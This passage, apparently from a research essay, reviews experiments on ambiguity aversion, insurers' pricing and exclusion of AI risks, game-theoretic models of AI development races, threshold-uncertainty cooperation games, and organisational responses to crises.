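Both columns show the direct choice between the two bags. In a second task, subjects compared the unknown bag with nine known bags whose odds rose step by step. The point where a subject switched between the known and unknown bags showed what known chance of winning she considered as good as the unknown bag. By this measure, between 63% and 78% of subjects, depending on the bet, were close to neutral, and the right-hand column leaves them out. Even in the classic case, the median subject considered the unknown bag as good as a 48% chance of winning, so not knowing the odds made it only slightly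 less attractive.

For AI, the most relevant of these bets is the small chance of a loss, because most people who worry about a catastrophe do not think it is the most likely outcome. The two columns show different results for this bet. Most subjects chose the unknown bag, but most of the 25 who were not close to neutral avoided it. The remaining subjects must therefore have chosen the unknown bag about four times in five, whereas they should have split roughly evenly if they had been indifferent. Perhaps many of them had a slight hope that the unknown bag would hold fewer than ten chips of their colour, too slight for the second task to detect.

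Kocher and colleagues also tried bets that mixed gains and losses. One of these, with a 90% chance of winning €10 and a 10% chance of losing €10, is arguably closest to a developer's position. In the direct choice, 58% of subjects took the unknown bag. In the second task, the median subject treated that bag as if it carried a 12% chance of losing, so the group leaned toward the unknown bag when asked directly and against it when working through a list.

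The journal version, *Ambiguity aversion is not universal* (2018), concludes that people are mostly neutral or even attracted to unknown odds when a bet involves losses or small chances. *Off the charts* (l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues, 2018), a study of almost 3,000 students in 30 countries, found aversion to unknown odds everywhere for gains, but much weaker aversion for losses. The evidence for aversion is therefore good only for gains with larger chances, and an analyst who assumes that people always avoid unknown odds is extrapolating from those bets to losses, which matter more for catastrophes.

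### Betting on one's own judgement

Few real decisions resemble a draw from an urn, because people usually know something about what they are deciding. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, tested whether this knowledge makes them more willing to bet. In the first experiment, 55 students answered quiz questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They could then bet on the answer or on a lottery with a chance of winning equal to that confidence. For example, a student who was 75% sure could bet on her answer or draw from a bag in which 75 of 100 numbered chips would win.

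Someone who dislikes unknown odds should take the lottery, because the 75% chance that her answer is right is only her own estimate. When students were no more than 50% confident, they bet on their own answers about a quarter of the time and took the lottery otherwise. When they were at least 75% confident, they bet on their answers in 55% of cases when playing for money and 69% when not.

To test the objection that people simply like to bet on whatever they think will probably happen, Heath and Tversky asked 108 students to predict events such as the next Oscar for best picture, where even a well-informed guess is likely to be wrong. The students gave many of their guesses less than a 50% chance. When they felt they knew the subject, they still preferred these guesses to an equivalent lottery 61% of the time, compared with 36% when they felt they did not.

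Another experiment used 12 students who considered themselves strong in politics and weak in football, and 11 who considered themselves the reverse. On average, they ranked bets in their strong subject highest, the lottery next, and bets in their weak subject lowest. But bets in their strong subject won least often, at 60%, compared with 64% in their weak subject, because the students were especially overconfident in their strong subject. The lottery would have won 69% of the time.

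Heath and Tversky also ran a test without asking for probabilities. They asked 68 students how much they would accept in place of a bet that paid $15 if a claim was true, such as that New York and San Francisco are more than 2,500 miles apart. Other students priced a bet on the opposite claim, so a fair average would be $7.50. The average was $7.12 for familiar subjects and $5.96 for unfamiliar ones, such as the distance between Beijing and Bangkok. Students valued a coin toss for the same prize at $7. They therefore found a bet less attractive than pure chance when they knew little about the subject, but not when they were uncertain about a familiar one.

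Their explanation is about credit and blame. Experts can credit a win to their knowledge and dismiss a loss as an upset, while novices are called lucky if they win and told they should have known better than to bet if they lose. On this account, people avoid the unknown urn because betting without knowing the mix of balls, which somebody could have counted, makes them feel like novices.

Later work fits this fairly well. *Ambiguity Aversion and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum, 2021) describes experiments in which people avoided unknown odds more strongly when others were watching. They avoided them less, or not at all, when the observers did not know which result the bettor wanted and so could not judge the choice. In another experiment, people paid more to bet on which of two apples had more seeds before anyone had cut them open than after someone else had counted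 the seeds, although the bettors knew equally little in both cases.

The psychologists Craig Fox and Amos Tversky found in 1995 that people's dislike of unknown odds also depends on whether they can compare the bet with a clearer one. As Fox and colleagues recount, people who looked at both urns together valued the unknown one much less. When separate groups each looked at only one urn, the difference shrank or disappeared. *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Paradox* (2001) repeated the comparison and also found a smaller gap when people judged the bets separately, but the gap did not disappear. It seems safe to say that a known alternative makes unknown odds look worse, but not that people ignore unknown odds without one.

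### From students to AI companies

The people who run AI companies are more like the self-declared football experts than like someone facing an unmarked urn. They know more than almost anyone about how their systems work, and they get a good deal of credit when things go well. If the competence effect applies to them, they will prefer a plan that depends on their own judgement to one whose results are better known, even if an outsider would think the odds equal. For example, they may prefer to release a model and rely on their own team to spot trouble, rather than accept a delay whose cost they can calculate. Heath and Tversky cite a similar observation about top managers, many of whom regularly bet on very uncertain ventures but reject any comparison with gambling.

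The same leaders are likely to be more cautious about subjects they feel they know little about. A company full of machine learning researchers may defer to outside specialists on whether its model could help someone make a virus, but trust its own judgment on whether the model will stay under human control. If so, the company will have stronger safeguards where it feels less expert, rather than where the danger is greater. This is a guess based on small experiments, but one could test it by comparing how a company treats two dangers that it rates as equally bad and equally uncertain, when it feels expert in only one of them.

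A board's decision may also depend on whether it compares alternatives. Directors who consider only a plan to build the next model may hardly notice how poor their information is. They will notice this more easily if they have to compare the plan with a more predictable use of the same money, such as selling more access to the current model.

Several limitations weaken these results. The "experts" were psychology students who had rated themselves on a nine-point scale, and they found out within five weeks whether they were right, whereas an executive who underestimates a rare catastrophe may see no sign of the mistake for years. The students also played for small sums, and participants in Kocher and colleagues' experiment could lose at most the €20 they had just received. Trautmann and van de Kuilen found mixed evidence on whether attitudes measured in the laboratory predict behaviour outside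 it.

Organisations could be either more or less averse to unknown odds than students are. An employee who must explain a decision to a superior is in much the same position as the subjects who chose in front of observers, which should make her more cautious. But an organisation can also spread its bets and hire specialists, which could make it less averse. Insurance is a useful case because it has all of these features and because insurers put a price on what they fear.

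### How insurers price what they do not know

An insurer normally starts with an actuary's estimate of the expected loss, and an underwriter then decides whether to sell the policy and on what terms. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance*, Robin Hogarth and Howard Kunreuther (1989) asked professional actuaries and other people with economic training to price insurance, some as sellers and some as buyers. When a loss was unlikely, both sellers and buyers set a higher price if its probability was ambiguous, and the effect was stronger among sellers. The effect weakened as the loss became more likely, and for very likely losses buyers set a lower price if the probability was ambiguous.

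Kunreuther, Hogarth and two colleagues later surveyed underwriters about dangers such as earthquakes and leaking underground tanks. Some descriptions gave an agreed probability and a known loss. In others, experts disagreed about the probability, the size of the loss was uncertain, or both. Underwriters set the highest prices when both were unclear, roughly 50% or more above their prices for the well-understood version. Only about a fifth of the surveyed underwriters responded, and the prices were hypothetical. Still, these professionals showed a clear dislike of unknown odds when the chance of a loss was small, a case where the results from students conflict.

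An insurer that charges more when it doesn't know the odds is hedging, because it stays in the market and the higher price compensates it for the uncertainty. It may withdraw if the regulator won't allow the higher price or customers won't pay it. The surveys therefore don't show that insurers refuse ambiguous risks, but they suggest how refusal could happen.

Insurers also worry about losses that occur together, even when they know the odds. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of costing it $1 million in a year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than two years out of a thousand. But if a single event would trigger every policy at once, it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The odds are known and the expected loss is the same in both cases, but the insurer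 needs far more capital to survive the second. It may sensibly refuse to sell those policies at any price its customers would accept.

### Terrorism cover after September 2001

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, most commercial insurance policies in the United States covered terrorism without mentioning it, and insurers charged nothing extra. The attacks cost insurers more than $30 billion. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, then dropped terrorism from most of their contracts as these came up for renewal. Without reinsurance, insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude terrorism too, and by early 2002 regulators in 45 states had agreed.

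Kunreuther and Erwann Michel-Kerjan have often used the example of O'Hare airport in Chicago. Before the attacks, the airport paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover. Afterwards, it could get only $150 million of cover, for $6.9 million a year. The price per dollar of cover had risen 276-fold. If we ignore costs and profit, and assume that any attack would use up the whole cover, the old premium would break even if an attack happened once every 6,000 years, and the new one if it happened about once every 22 years. It is hard to believe that the insurers had changed their estimate of the risk by that much. They were charging for something else, perhaps ambiguity or the shortage of capital after a huge loss.

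Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002. The act cancelled existing terrorism exclusions and required insurers to offer commercial customers this cover again, although customers could decline it. In return, the federal government would pay 90% of an insurer's losses above a deductible after a certified attack. The act capped combined payments by insurers and the government at $100 billion a year. About a quarter of the large companies tracked by the broker Marsh bought the cover in 2003, rising to nearly 60% within a few years as prices came down.

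The act reduced how much an insurer could lose but gave no information about how likely an attack was. That fits the view that insurers had mainly feared a ruinous loss. But this evidence is limited, because insurers had to offer the cover, and everyone may have become less worried as years passed without another attack in the United States on the scale of 2001. Besides, an insurer that followed maxmin would also charge less once the government had taken on most of the worst-case loss.

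### Excluding AI

Insurance for AI has started out much as insurance for terrorism did. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, describes how ordinary business policies came to cover losses from AI because nothing in them excluded those losses, which lawyers call "silent AI". An insurer that renewed such a policy without addressing AI kept to its status quo while its exposure grew. The same had happened with hacking and data breaches, and over the past twenty years insurers have excluded those losses from their general policies and built a separate market in cyber insurance.

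In January 2026 the data company Verisk, through its Insurance Services Office, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The office drafts the standard wording that most American insurers use for commercial general liability insurance, which covers a business if it injures someone or damages their property. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's description of the three forms. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the separate cover for a company's products and completed work.

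Some insurers had already written their own exclusions. W. R. Berkley, an American commercial insurer, drafted what it called an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional firms. It applies to almost any use or development of AI by anyone, not only to generative AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG and Great American had also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI.

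A filing of this kind lets an insurer add the exclusion to particular policies but doesn't require it to, and customers may go elsewhere if it does. AIG told the *Financial Times* that it had no plans to use its exclusions at that point. In July 2026 Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Jergler that more insurers were filing to use the Verisk forms. She expected them to adopt the forms soon, but said they were still weighing their options. It might not be clear how many would use the forms until policies came up for renewal. Allen (2026) calls the trend a retreat in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, but that describes the filings better than what is known so far about the policies.

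Brokers, who are paid to find cover for clients, have pushed back. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warned in October against a broad exclusion and said there had been very few claims so far. His colleague Nick Studer argued that AI is now so mixed up with ordinary business that nobody will be able to separate its part in a loss. For example, a delivery company might face a claim over an accident in which the driver was tired, the brakes were worn, and a language model had planned the route. If the company's policy excluded any injury "arising out of" generative AI, lawyers could argue for years over whether the exclusion applied.

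While established insurers were drafting exclusions, others were selling cover for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies through the Lloyd's of London market. These pay out when an AI system performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment, for example if a chatbot's accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a San Francisco start-up that launched the same year, combines insurance for AI agents with an audit of their safety.

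Specialist AI insurers face the same uncertain technology as large general insurers, but they start from a different position. A general insurer may have thousands of old policies that cover AI without mentioning it, and it did not examine any of those customers' systems. A specialist starts with no exposure, chooses its customers, tests their systems and limits what it will pay. This brings part of an unknown risk closer to being measurable, although a drop in a chatbot's accuracy is very different from the disasters that worry governments. A general insurer that excludes AI but keeps selling its main policy is hedging, and so is a specialist that sells AI cover with a low limit.

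### Unknown odds or too many claims at once?

The exclusions could be a larger-scale version of Ellsberg's urns, with insurers avoiding AI because they don't know the odds. Insurers sometimes talk this way. An underwriter at the insurer Mosaic told the *Financial Times* that the output of large language models was too much of a "black box". Lyons also mentions that insurers have little loss history to work with.

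But insurers talk at least as much about losses that arrive together. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line, which could let through a whole run of defective goods, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once. Doyle, too, wanted to understand how AI risks add up across customers. This fear is reasonable because so many businesses rely on the same few models, and insurers would have it even if they knew the exact probability of a failure.

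The wording of the exclusions does not fit that explanation very well. An insurer that feared only shared failures could cap its total losses from any one model, or exclude only claims caused by a fault that affected many customers. The Verisk forms instead base the exclusion on whether generative AI was involved, so they would exclude a loss caused by a tool that one company built and only it used. They also may not apply to the camera in Lyons's example, because the definition covers systems that can create "content or responses" and the camera only passes or fails parts. However, an insurer may find it hard to work out which customers depend on which models, and may choose a crude exclusion because it is easy to write.

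The two explanations are also harder to separate than they look. Suppose the insurer with 1,000 policies in the earlier example faces independent losses but cannot tell whether the chance of each is 0.5% or 2%. Its yearly bill will be near either $5 million or $20 million. Selling more policies will not average this out, because if the insurer's estimate is too low, it is too low for every customer. An unknown rate therefore behaves like a correlated loss, and even an insurer with no special dislike of ambiguity has reason to charge more for it. This reasoning does not apply in the same way to a student making a single small bet on an urn, so an insurer's caution may be ordinary prudence even if similar caution in the student looks like a psychological quirk.

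Customers may also know more than the insurer. The companies most eager to buy AI cover could be those that have already seen their systems misbehave. Ellsberg noted that a player might wonder whether someone had rigged the unknown urn, and later experimenters dealt with this by letting players choose which colour to bet on. An insurer's only comparable protection is to inspect the system before selling the policy, as the specialists do.

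Unknown odds alone do not seem to keep insurers away. Lloyd's underwriters covered satellites in the 1960s, when there had been too few launches to estimate a failure rate well, and specialist insurers now sell AI policies with hardly any claims data. In both cases the insurer could limit its losses. Fear of a ruinous loss therefore seems to explain outright refusals better than unknown odds do, while unknown odds better explain high prices. The coming years should provide a cleaner test, because insurers will learn more about the odds as claims come in, but their customers will probably keep using the same few models, so one fault could still lead many of them to claim at once. If insurers then drop their exclusions, unknown odds were the main obstacle, but if they keep them until a government or someone else agrees to take the largest losses, the main obstacle was the fear of simultaneous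 claims.

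## What changes when rivals face the same unknown danger?

An insurer that excludes AI from its policies stops paying for AI accidents whatever other insurers do, but a developer that slows down because it cannot judge a danger benefits much less from its caution. If a rival does not slow down too, the disaster may happen anyway, and the rival will probably take the market in the meantime. Caution that makes sense for a lone actor can therefore fail when developers are racing. The outcome depends on how dangerous each developer thinks the technology is, and sometimes on what it expects the other to do.

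### Two developers and one prize

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to be Careful or Fast. If they choose the same speed, each has an even chance of the prize. If only one is Fast, it wins. The probability of a disaster is zero if both are Careful, q if one is Fast, and 2q if both are Fast. In a disaster, nobody gets the prize and both developers lose 200.

| Developer | Rival | Developer's expected value | If q = 5% | If q = 30% |
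|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Fast | Careful | 100 − 300q | 85 | 10 |
| Careful | Fast | −200q | −10 | −60 |
| Fast | Fast | 50 − 500q | 25 | −100 |

The second row, for example, combines a gain of 100 with probability 1 − q and a loss of 200 with probability q.

Without a rival, the developer would win the prize at either speed, so it would be Careful however small q was. With a rival, it does better to be Fast when q is below 1/6 (about 16.7%) and Careful when q is above 1/6, whatever its rival chooses. Both developers always do worse when both are Fast than when both are Careful. Below 1/6 the game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer follows its own interest and both end up worse off.

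Speed creates no value here, because it only moves the prize from one developer to the other. A company that owned both developers would never race them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the danger a developer imposes on others separately from the contest for the prize, and we can do the same with this game. If a Fast developer had to compensate its rival for the extra 200q of expected loss, it would race only when q was below 10%, where the prize alone is worth the risk.

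If the developers know only that q lies between 5% and 30%, one that plans for the high end, as the maxmin rule requires, will be Careful, and one that trusts the low end will be Fast. Two developers with the same evidence can therefore do opposite things. If q is 30%, the Careful developer has cut the chance of disaster from 60% to 30%, but it has lost the prize and still faces a danger it would never have accepted if it were the only developer.

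So far, a developer that has settled on a value of q doesn't need to guess what its rival will do. This changes if the danger comes mainly from whoever is in front, so that a second Fast developer adds only half as much danger as the first. Fast is then the better reply to a Careful rival only when q is below 1/6 (about 16.7%), but the better reply to a Fast rival whenever q is below 2/7 (about 28.6%). Between those two values, each developer wants to do whatever the other does. A developer that plans on 17.5%, the middle of the range for q, will choose Fast if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do so.

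### What rivals know about each other

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman asked whether a race becomes safer when the teams know more about one another. In their model, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on capability rather than on how much safety teams give up.

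The model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| Maximum capability and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that, in every case they compared, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak has no special reason to take extra risks. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk, although a weak team wins only if the other is weaker still. If everyone knows both capabilities, close races are the dangerous ones. The leader sets its safety at its lead divided by e, because any more safety would give the second team a reason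 to cut corners and overtake it. When e is 1, a leader with a lead of only 0.2 accepts an 80% chance of disaster.

More teams usually make things worse. In the first row, where no team knows its own capability or any rival's, going from two teams to five raises the probability of disaster from 0% to 60%. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this case, because teams knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Today's frontier developers can compare their models on public tests, so they have lost some of the protection that ignorance provided.

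In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Two states compete, and if their scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is now the usual mathematical constant and m measures how "decisive" the race is. Suppose the states are level and one of them lowers its safety by 0.1. If m is 1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 52.5%, which is hardly worth the danger. If m is 20, its chance rises to 88%.

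More decisive races are more dangerous for most values of the model's other parameters. Decisiveness also affects whether openness makes a race safer. When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are nearly level cut safety drastically. In a race that depends a lot on luck, the first effect is larger, so public knowledge is safer than secrecy. In a highly decisive race, secrecy is safer if enmity is also high. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the switch comes when decisiveness, m, reaches 6. They also tested a version in which the loser's safety affects the outcome, as it would if both states ran dangerous tests. Both states then took less care, because each state's precautions set back only itself in the race, while its rival shared the benefit.

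Historical cases illustrate the model. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, it showed the United States that it was close behind, and Eisenhower sped up the American satellite, which he had given a low priority. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s and set off no race. Secrecy could also make things worse, as when American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because nobody measured how decisive each race was and one can usually find a case to fit each prediction.

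A state that wrongly believes a small lead will decide the race will still cut corners to get it. Emery-Xu and colleagues worried in 2023 that hype about language models would have this effect, because surveyed experts thought human-level AI was decades away. Progress since then has been much faster than those experts expected, which weakens the example, but an exaggerated belief in the value of a small lead would still be dangerous.

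In both models, rivals may not know each other's capabilities, but they know exactly how much danger each cut in safety brings. Developers who can't estimate the danger may know neither. The results therefore support the conclusion that publishing how close the competitors are can make a race more dangerous, but they don't show that publishing evidence about the danger itself would do so.

### Stopping only if the other stops

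At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines why this is hard. In its model, two firms advance a technology until each decides to stop, after which it cannot restart. The chance of a disaster depends on how far the leading firm has gone, and the danger ends once both have stopped. The firms keep earning money from what they have already built.

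A firm keeps going as long as the next step would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the chance that the step causes a disaster that ends everything. Suppose a step would add 3% to profits by improving the product and another 5% by taking customers from an equally advanced rival. Competition can then push both firms on until a step has an 8% chance of causing disaster. With no customers to take, they would stop at 3%. The race cannot go past 8% if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will stop too.

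If the news travels slowly, the firm that stops first loses ground and is still exposed to the danger its rival creates. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Doubting that the rival is sensible has a similar effect. Fudenberg and Koh consider a version where each firm would prefer to stop at once if the other did, but suspects that its rival is a type that never stops. With little trust, the firms always race to disaster. With moderate trust, either immediate stopping or endless racing can be an equilibrium. With a lot of trust, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever.

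Better monitoring does not always help, because a firm that will soon find out that its rival has stopped may be tempted to wait for the rival to go first. When trust is moderate, a modest improvement in monitoring can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early, and only a further improvement restores it. But very fast detection does help, which complicates the older models' case for secrecy. Rivals may be safer if they learn promptly that a competitor has stopped, even if they would be safer not knowing how close it was.

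*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two states that must either race towards superintelligence or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, based on surveys of researchers. If each state thinks a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they fear catastrophe less than losing, both race, most readily when they are nearly level. In between, both may prefer a joint pause but not trust each other to keep it, or the leader may pause while the laggard takes the opportunity to race. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause possible in more cases, because neither state can be confident that racing would bring victory. This agrees with the finding that less decisive races are safer.

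Roussel and colleagues also argue that a pause is becoming more likely because the perceived harm from losing control is rising. Their evidence here is weaker, since much of it comes from petitions, surveys of researchers and opinion polls, which reveal little about what governments believe. Two of them also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a pause. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma for a different reason. It argues that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race too. This effect can't arise in the simple two-developer game, because the players choose at the same time.

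An experiment suggests that people respond to their rivals' choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose between Safe and Unsafe development over at least five rounds. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also brought a larger immediate reward, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants did not choose Safe more often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were nearly twice as high if their rival had chosen it in the previous round. Players who had fallen behind also tended to choose Unsafe more, although the statistical evidence for this is weaker.

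Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns after their preregistered predictions failed, so the patterns need confirming. The players also did not share a danger, because the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. But if frontier developers behave the same way, a better estimate of q will change their conduct less than the two-developer game suggests, because they will be watching each other more than the danger.

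### A threshold that nobody can locate

The danger in *Racing to Ruin* is equivalent to an unknown threshold that the technology can safely reach but not pass. Economists who study climate change have tested how groups behave near such a threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to twenty chips to a common pool, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

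When the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. When they knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten reached it. When they knew the loss but knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, all ten groups failed, as did all ten that knew neither. Groups that didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets than those that did, averaging about 166 chips, but then contributed fewer than 80.

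The incentives explain most of this. If the threshold is known to be 150 and everyone else gives fifteen chips, a student who holds back a €1 chip saves 95 cents and loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip above 100 lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the student, so with the usual 5-cent return, a chip that costs €1 brings the student only 20 cents. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten students together. Everyone would gain if all of them paid, but each does better by holding back, so uncertainty about the threshold recreates the prisoner's dilemma.

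The same sum shows how narrow the uncertainty has to be. If w is the width of the range, a €1 chip pays for itself when

15/w + 0.05 ≥ 1,

which means that w can be at most about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with ranges on either side of that width.

| Threshold | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who gave at least what they had pledged |
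|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 condition contributed enough to have at least a 30% chance of safety, but every group in the next two conditions was certain to fail. The top and bottom rows probably come from the same groups as the 2012 results, which they match closely, so they should not count as a second confirmation.

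The figure of 15.8 depends on the size of the loss. If the loss were €30 instead of €15, cooperation could survive a range about twice as wide. Developers of a technology that might kill them along with everyone else could in principle cooperate despite a great deal of uncertainty. But their cooperation depends on the loss they expect to bear themselves, so a company that thinks mainly about its own bankruptcy will stop cooperating at a lower level of uncertainty.

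The students in both studies knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely. This is risk in the narrow sense, and AI developers have less information than that. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2011), in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, had already tested groups that didn't know the odds. Groups of six started with €40 each and contributed over ten rounds. If a group missed the threshold, its members lost 90% of their remaining money. All ten groups that knew the threshold was €120 reached it. In each of two versions with an unknown threshold but known odds, only two groups in ten contributed that much. When the odds were also unknown, one group in ten did so in one version and none did in the other.

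Some of this shortfall was sensible, because when every threshold from €0 to €240 was equally likely, a group could expect to earn the most by contributing €100. Most of the drop came from not knowing the threshold, though not knowing the odds seems to have added to it somewhat. Results from other experiments conflict on whether unknown odds do any extra harm, according to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*.

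When uncertainty was greatest, a group's total contribution also depended heavily on how it began. In the version with the least information, one group put in €6 in the first round and €26 in total, while another put in €14 in the first round and €118 in total. Dannenberg and colleagues concluded that players who don't know the target follow each other, much as players did in the AI race experiment. An early move towards safety by one developer may therefore matter more when the danger is unclear.

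Better information may also restore cooperation partway through. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a similar ten-round game in which some groups learned more about the threshold at the halfway point. At first they knew only that it was between $0 and $240. After a warning that it was between $108 and $132, seven of ten groups contributed at least $120, compared with three of ten that had no warning and nine of ten that knew the threshold from the start. With a vaguer warning of $84 to $156, only four of ten did. With so few groups, the difference between seven and three could be chance, but the precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half. Only two of the groups that received it contributed the $132 that would have made them safe.

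For AI, these experiments suggest that agreeing on how terrible a catastrophe would be is not enough to prevent it. Every student knew that missing the threshold would be costly, and uncertainty about the size of the loss did not hurt cooperation. The groups failed because nobody could tell whether one more contribution would make the difference. A developer deciding whether to train a slightly larger model is in much the same position, except that the students were given a range for the threshold and the developer has not been.

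### What the models leave out

The two-developer game is played once, but real developers release one model after another. Suppose the game is repeated with a new prize each time, and each developer stays Careful until the other is Fast, then is Fast in every later round. If q is 5%, the first developer to choose Fast gets 85 instead of 50 in that round, a gain of 35, but only 25 instead of 50 in each later round. After two more rounds it has lost more than it gained, so racing is not worthwhile if both expect the contest to continue. This works only if no single victory ends the competition, and people who expect a decisive lead in AI believe that one would. *The IAEA Solution* describes another arrangement that can enforce itself over time, in which the laggard gives up the dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries.

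Both arrangements require each side to see what the other is doing. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race with many rounds, in which developers who ignore safety may be found out, and customers then refuse their products. If we add this to the two-developer game with q at 5%, a 37% chance of exposure is enough to make Careful the better reply to a Careful rival. But customers can't easily tell how much testing a company skipped, and states have even more difficulty checking what another state is training in secret.

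More rivals also weaken restraint. If five developers share the prize equally when all are Careful, each expects only 20, so it has more to gain by switching to Fast. Fast is then the better reply to four Careful rivals whenever q is below about 26.7%, instead of 16.7%. The chance that at least one developer trusts the low end of the range also rises.

These models also leave out small accidents that frighten everyone. Disaster either ends the contest or comes after it, so nobody learns from a near miss. In the two-developer game, an accident that raised the bottom of the range from 5% to 20% would make even the optimist Careful, without any agreement or monitoring, but only if both developers saw the accident and interpreted it the same way. If only one sees it, that developer has good reason to warn its rival, because it gains if the rival slows down too. The rival knows this, so it may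 not believe the warning.

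## How do leaders decide in a crisis when they cannot judge the danger?

Developers in a race usually have months to decide how careful to be, but a government that discovers an attack or a rival's sudden advance may have only days. In the 1960s the political scientist Charles Hermann defined a crisis as a situation that threatens something leaders value highly, takes them by surprise, and gives them little time to respond. Surprise usually means that nobody has prepared an estimate of the danger, and the lack of time makes it hard to produce a good one. Some scholars expect leaders to fall back on routine, while others expect doubt to push them into striking first. A third view is that most leaders who attack feel no doubt.

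### Falling back on routine

In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued that individuals, groups and organisations react to threats in much the same way. They take in less information, from fewer sources, and a few people at the top make more of the decisions. The organisation then does whatever it has practised most.

A practised response can be an active one. An army's routine may be to mobilise, and an AI company used to quick releases might react to a frightening rival with another quick release.

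Staw and his colleagues based their thesis on earlier research, such as experiments on stress, and collected no new data, so the case for it depends heavily on later tests. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* compared the thesis with prospect theory, in which people who face a likely loss take more risks to avoid it. The two seem to conflict, since a company that is losing customers could retreat into routine, as the thesis predicts, or gamble on something new. The study separated the aspects of a threat that each theory emphasises, and found that threats affected organisations' actions much as earlier work had predicted, but opportunities did not. George and three co-authors (2006) also combined the theories to predict how organisations respond when their legitimacy is at stake.

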